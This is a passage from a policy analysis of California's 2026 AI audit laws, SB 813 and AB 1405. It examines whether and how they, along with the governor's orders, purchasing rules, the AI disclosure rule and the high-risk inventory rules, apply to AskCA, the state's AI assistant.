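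One earlier version would have affected AskCA more directly. Its commission would have kept formal ties with state agencies that use AI and provided technical expertise and risk assessment. The enacted law only requires the Government Operations Agency to consult other public agencies "as appropriate".

### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 requires the same agency to open an online registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

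The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets several rules for registered auditors:

- They can't audit a system that they helped to design, build or run in any significant way.
- The people doing the audit can't seek a job with the client while it is under way.
- They can't assign someone who, in the past 12 months, worked for the client and had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.
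- Their report must give the basis for the results and disclose anything within the audit's scope that they didn't assess.
- They must keep their supporting documents for at least 10 years.

Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of some of these rules. Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry.

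AB 1405 requires auditors to describe their methods and credentials, but it doesn't require them to pass an exam. The agency must state on its website that registration isn't an endorsement.

The registry could cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the agency's estimate in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Legislators have rewritten much of the bill since then, so the figure may be out of date. Auditors will pay annual fees, which can't exceed the reasonable cost of running the program.

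### Arguments for and against the laws

Sen. Jerry McNerney argues that AI poses serious risks and that California has to act because the federal government hasn't. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from his office, he says that independent assessments will help keep the technology "safe and beneficial" and that a panel advising the governor had recommended them. Fox-Sowell (2026) reported in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* that Newsom also presented the laws as a response to recent AI incidents and called for national rules.

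OpenAI endorsed both bills on the day Newsom signed them. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would prefer the federal government to require independent assessments, because federal rules could set the same standards for assessors everywhere. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to fill the gap. Gizmodo noted that Anthropic, which supplies AskCA's model, had also endorsed the bills. The companies' support may mean that the laws are practical, but it may also mean that they demand little of AI developers.

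The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 in a letter on August 25. Its members include OpenAI, which supported the bill two weeks later. The alliance's main concern is that California will develop criteria that differ from the more than 20 AI standards already published by a joint committee of two international standards bodies. A company that operates in several states and countries could then need different assessments for the same product.

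SB 813 doesn't rule out the fragmentation the alliance fears, because the agency has to align its criteria with existing standards only "to the extent practicable". Other states are also setting up their own systems. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) counts California as the third state with this kind of law, after Connecticut and Virginia, although McNerney's office calls SB 813 the first in the nation. But California's agency must try to avoid duplication, for example by accepting reports that companies prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. The alliance's fear is reasonable, but nobody can tell how much fragmentation there will be until the agency publishes its criteria.

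The alliance also objects that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for assessors, and that it could make audits voluntary in name only. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so companies might pay for audits mainly to protect themselves in court.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, was more positive, telling CIO Dive that the laws are a first step toward a system with more required audits. Bogen also said that safety audits work best against defined expectations, which California has yet to write.

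### Whether AskCA needs an audit

California's new requirements apply to auditors, although the shared date could suggest that the laws cover AskCA. Fox-Sowell's article adds to this impression by mentioning the state's "new audit requirements" and then turning to AskCA. SB 813 states that it doesn't require "any person, partnership, or corporation" to undergo a covered AI audit before running an AI system. That list omits state agencies, but nothing in the law requires the Office of Data and Innovation (ODI) to undergo one. AB 1405 applies only once somebody offers or carries out an audit.

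Other recent laws require audits, but not of tools like AskCA. California's SB 1119 requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbots, but AskCA helps people find government services, and its pilot is open only to adults. Illinois requires annual independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced models. That law may well cover Anthropic, but an audit of Anthropic wouldn't examine the searches, instructions and knowledge base that ODI added to Claude. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act also applies to the companies that develop these models, and requires them to publish a safety framework.

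ODI could still choose to commission an audit. If it hired a firm before 2029 to check whether AskCA follows the state's rule on labeling chatbots, the firm wouldn't have to register. After that it probably would, because neither law limits covered audits to private companies. An earlier version of AB 1405 applied only to audits that a state statute required, but the final definition is broad enough to include voluntary ones.

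Three questions about such an audit remain open:

- **Checks by the state's own staff:** AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, but it bars any unregistered "person" from conducting a covered audit and doesn't define that word. ODI's employees, or the California State Auditor, might or might not need to register.
- **The meaning of "state law":** Many of the state's rules on generative AI are in an administrative manual and not in a statute. An audit of whether ODI followed the manual might not be a covered audit.
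- **The start date:** The agency begins issuing registration numbers on January 1, 2029, the day the ban on unregistered auditors starts. AB 1405 protects some audits that other laws require, but a voluntary audit of AskCA that was under way that day might have to stop until the auditor had registered.

RegLab and U.S. Digital Response help evaluate AskCA, but they probably don't conduct covered audits, because they measure the quality of its answers rather than its compliance with the law. If either took on a covered audit of AskCA after 2028, the ban on auditing one's own work could disqualify it, depending on how much it had helped design AskCA.

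### Whether an audit would find wrong answers

A covered AI audit could miss wrong answers. Suppose AskCA wrongly tells a woman opening a bakery that she doesn't need a health permit. An auditor might confirm that the chat carries an AI label, and that ODI deletes old conversations on time and has completed the state's risk assessment. AskCA could pass all these checks and keep giving the same wrong answer, because no state law appears to set an accuracy standard for it.

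An audit could help indirectly if ODI adopted a written standard. For example, ODI might require its staff to test 200 questions every month and correct any serious error within a week. AB 1405 requires the auditor to report whether the client has followed its own safety standards, if the audit covers them. The auditor would then check whether ODI's staff had run the tests, and could examine the results as evidence.

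An independent verification organization might go further. The agency has to consider whether each organization can assess the risks of a system "in operation", so ODI could ask one to put questions to AskCA and score the answers. The usefulness of the result would still depend on what ODI asked it to test.

Residents might not see the findings automatically. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client but doesn't require anyone to publish it. A private company could keep the report confidential, but this would be harder for ODI because it is subject to the Public Records Act. ODI could still withhold exempt parts.

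### The Government Operations Agency's two roles

The agency that will oversee AI auditors also has a stake in AskCA. Governor Newsom's March 2026 order made the agency responsible for developing the pilot and listed ODI as one of the agency's departments. In the governor's launch announcement, agency secretary Nick Maduros said the assistant was "removing steps in the process and improving efficiency".

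If an independent verification organization reported that AskCA was unreliable, the agency whose secretary had promoted AskCA could later decide whether the organization kept its designation. There is no evidence that the agency would punish an auditor for a negative report, but an auditor might soften its findings to be safe, and the public would have reason to question a favorable report.

SB 813's independence rules don't make clear whether an independent verification organization is independent enough to assess AskCA. The agency must consider whether an assessor has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses or on that party's affiliates. The agency could count as an affiliate of ODI, and an assessor depends on the agency for its status. But if that kind of dependence counted, no independent verification organization could assess AskCA, which legislators probably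 didn't intend.

The overlap under SB 813 came from late amendments. A July 2026 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a version of the bill that gave the work to a different agency, Business and Consumer Services. When legislators removed the commission, they moved its remaining duties to the Government Operations Agency, which was already due to run the AB 1405 registry.

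There are some safeguards. Independent verification organizations report to the Legislature as well as the agency, and an auditor facing removal from the registry gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. If the agency concludes that an accounting firm has broken the rules, the California Board of Accountancy investigates, so an accountant would depend less on the agency than other auditors would. As a further safeguard, the agency could adopt a regulation that sends any complaint about an audit of its own departments to an outside body.

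The conflict is hypothetical for now, because the agency has no designated or registered auditors to oversee and ODI hasn't announced an audit. It will matter more if California starts requiring audits of government AI.

### What the governor's orders require

Newsom has issued two executive orders on generative AI. In the 2023 order, N-12-23, he told state agencies to prepare to use it. The California Department of Technology's *Executive Orders Related to IT* lists a report on uses and risks, purchasing guidelines, staff training, and "sandboxes" (separate environments for testing software). The order affects AskCA mainly through the rules agencies wrote to carry it out.

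The March 2026 order, N-5-26, called for a pilot organized by life event, and AskCA fits that description. The California Governor's Office set no accuracy target for the pilot and didn't require an independent evaluation. The order creates no rights that people can enforce in court, so a resident couldn't sue ODI for failing to comply with it.

Two other parts of the 2026 order could affect Anthropic, the company behind AskCA's model. One concerns companies that the federal government labels supply-chain risks, as it has labeled Anthropic. The state's chief information security officer must review new labels, and if the officer finds one improper, two state departments must issue guidance to keep it easy to buy from that company. California's agreement with Anthropic is consistent with a finding that the company's label is improper, but the state doesn't appear to have published one.

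The other part concerns certifications in which companies would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. The order only told two departments to recommend certifications within 120 days, although Fox-Sowell described the state as requiring contractors to address these risks. The state has apparently not published a certification from Anthropic that covers AskCA.

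### Risk assessments and purchasing rules

The State Administrative Manual, which sets policy for state departments, contains the state's detailed rules on generative AI. They apply to all generative AI "procured or developed by a state entity", according to the California Department of General Services' *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy Introduction*. The rules cover AskCA because ODI built the assistant and uses another company's model.

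The California Department of Technology's *Summary of Changes to the State Administrative Manual (SAM)* outlines the main requirements:

| Section | What it requires | Public evidence about AskCA |
|---|---|---|
| 4986.5 | Follow the state's cloud computing policy | ODI says it stores data in the United States but doesn't name the host. |
| 4986.6 | Run proofs of concept in a Department of Technology sandbox, and early working products in an environment it has approved | The department provides security support. The state hasn't disclosed where AskCA runs. |
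| 4986.7 | Complete assessments and project planning before buying or developing the system | ODI has apparently published none. |
| 4986.8 | Follow the state's process for managing technology projects | ODI describes testing and updates but not this process. |
| 4986.9 | Follow the purchasing and disclosure rules for generative AI | The statewide terms with Anthropic are public, but any documents specific to AskCA apparently are not. |

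Sections 4986.7 and 4986.8 apply to an "IT Project", and the state hasn't said whether AskCA is formally one. "Prototype" could mean either a proof of concept or an early product. The Skills Matching tool on CalCareers uses the same engine as AskCA and is open to everyone, so at least that use would be hard to call a proof of concept.

The most important document is the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), which gives departments a method for judging risks to state data, privacy and the public's welfare. It is based partly on the AI risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Industry Insider reported that every purchase of generative AI must include this assessment, whatever the level of risk. The Business Software Alliance would rather have companies do this kind of assessment than hire outside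 auditors, which is close to what California already asks of its own departments.

This kind of assessment has a weakness, since the department that wants the tool helps judge its risks. Under the state's 2024 purchasing guidelines, the Department of General Services helps with the assessment, but each agency decides for itself whether to buy. Jeffery Marino, who was ODI's director when AskCA launched, told StateScoop in *‘Tools, not rules’* that "the departments themselves are responsible" for risks and unintended consequences. Under ODI's conditions of use, however, people use AskCA at their own risk. ODI can answer within state government for AskCA's mistakes and still refuse to compensate users for them, but users may find the two positions hard to reconcile.

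The state also requires a completed privacy assessment to be "accessible upon request", but doesn't specify whose request, so this may only cover requests from other state officials. Anyone can try to get AskCA's completed risk and privacy assessments (forms SIMM 5305-F and SIMM 5310-C) by sending ODI a public records request. ODI might remove security details, but the rest would show which risks it identified before the launch and how it planned to address them.

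### Telling people that they are using AI

SB 896, a 2024 law, requires state agencies to tell people when generative AI produced a communication and to explain how to contact a human employee. The requirement applies when an agency uses generative AI "to directly communicate with a person regarding government services and benefits" (Counsel Stack, *California § 11549.66*, 2024), which includes AskCA. Of the rules that apply to AskCA, this is the easiest for users to check.

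*Cal. Gov. Code § 11549.66* (2024) requires the agency to display the notice prominently throughout a chatbot conversation. For audio, the agency must give a spoken notice at the start and end. AskCA accepts spoken questions, but the state hasn't announced spoken answers. If ODI added them, it would need the spoken notice too.

AskCA's public pages are headed "California government AI assistant" and labeled "Prototype". If this heading stays on screen during a chat, it probably meets the requirement, although a strict reader might want a plainer statement that AI wrote the answers. Pilot testers can check whether the heading disappears when they scroll through a long reply or use a phone.

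The evidence on human contact is weaker. ODI gives an email address for questions and errors in its conditions of use but doesn't say there whether a person will reply. The law also requires the communication itself to include the contact information or a link to it. An address only in the conditions of use might not be enough, so testers should look for an address or link in the chat.

Even full compliance with the law might not help someone with an urgent problem, because the law refers to an employee of the agency that uses the AI. For AskCA, that agency is ODI, whose employees can correct the assistant but can't approve an unemployment claim or extend a grant deadline.

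The rule may also apply to the Skills Matching tool. Helping people find state jobs is a government service in the ordinary sense, so CalHR would be wise to give the same notice and a way to reach its staff. A 2026 bill, AB 2412, would have changed the rule, but its author canceled the final committee hearing in June, according to CalMatters' *AB 2412* (2026).

### The inventory of high-risk systems

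The Department of Technology must keep an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose to use. It reports on the inventory to two legislative committees every year. The inventory covers systems still in development, so a prototype can qualify.

The definition of an automated decision system is much like the one in SB 947, the law on automated decisions at work. The system's output, such as a recommendation, must assist or replace a person's discretionary decision and materially affect people. A high-risk system must also play a part in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about housing, jobs or health care.

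AskCA probably falls outside this definition because it explains services and gives links, while a county or state employee decides separately whether someone qualifies. The answer would be less clear if AskCA told a family that a program wasn't worth applying for, because the family could lose benefits by following that recommendation. Whether the recommendation falls under the definition depends on whether the "decision" can be the family's own choice to apply or has to be an official's.

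The Skills Matching tool comes closer to meeting the definition because it recommends job classifications, and employment is one of the high-risk subjects. As with the employment discrimination rules, whether it is covered depends on whether optional advice to applicants counts.

If ODI later let AskCA judge eligibility or fill in applications, the case for listing it in the inventory would be much stronger. The state doesn't appear to have said whether either tool is listed. Residents can ask the Department of Technology for its latest annual report and, if AskCA isn't in it, ask why.
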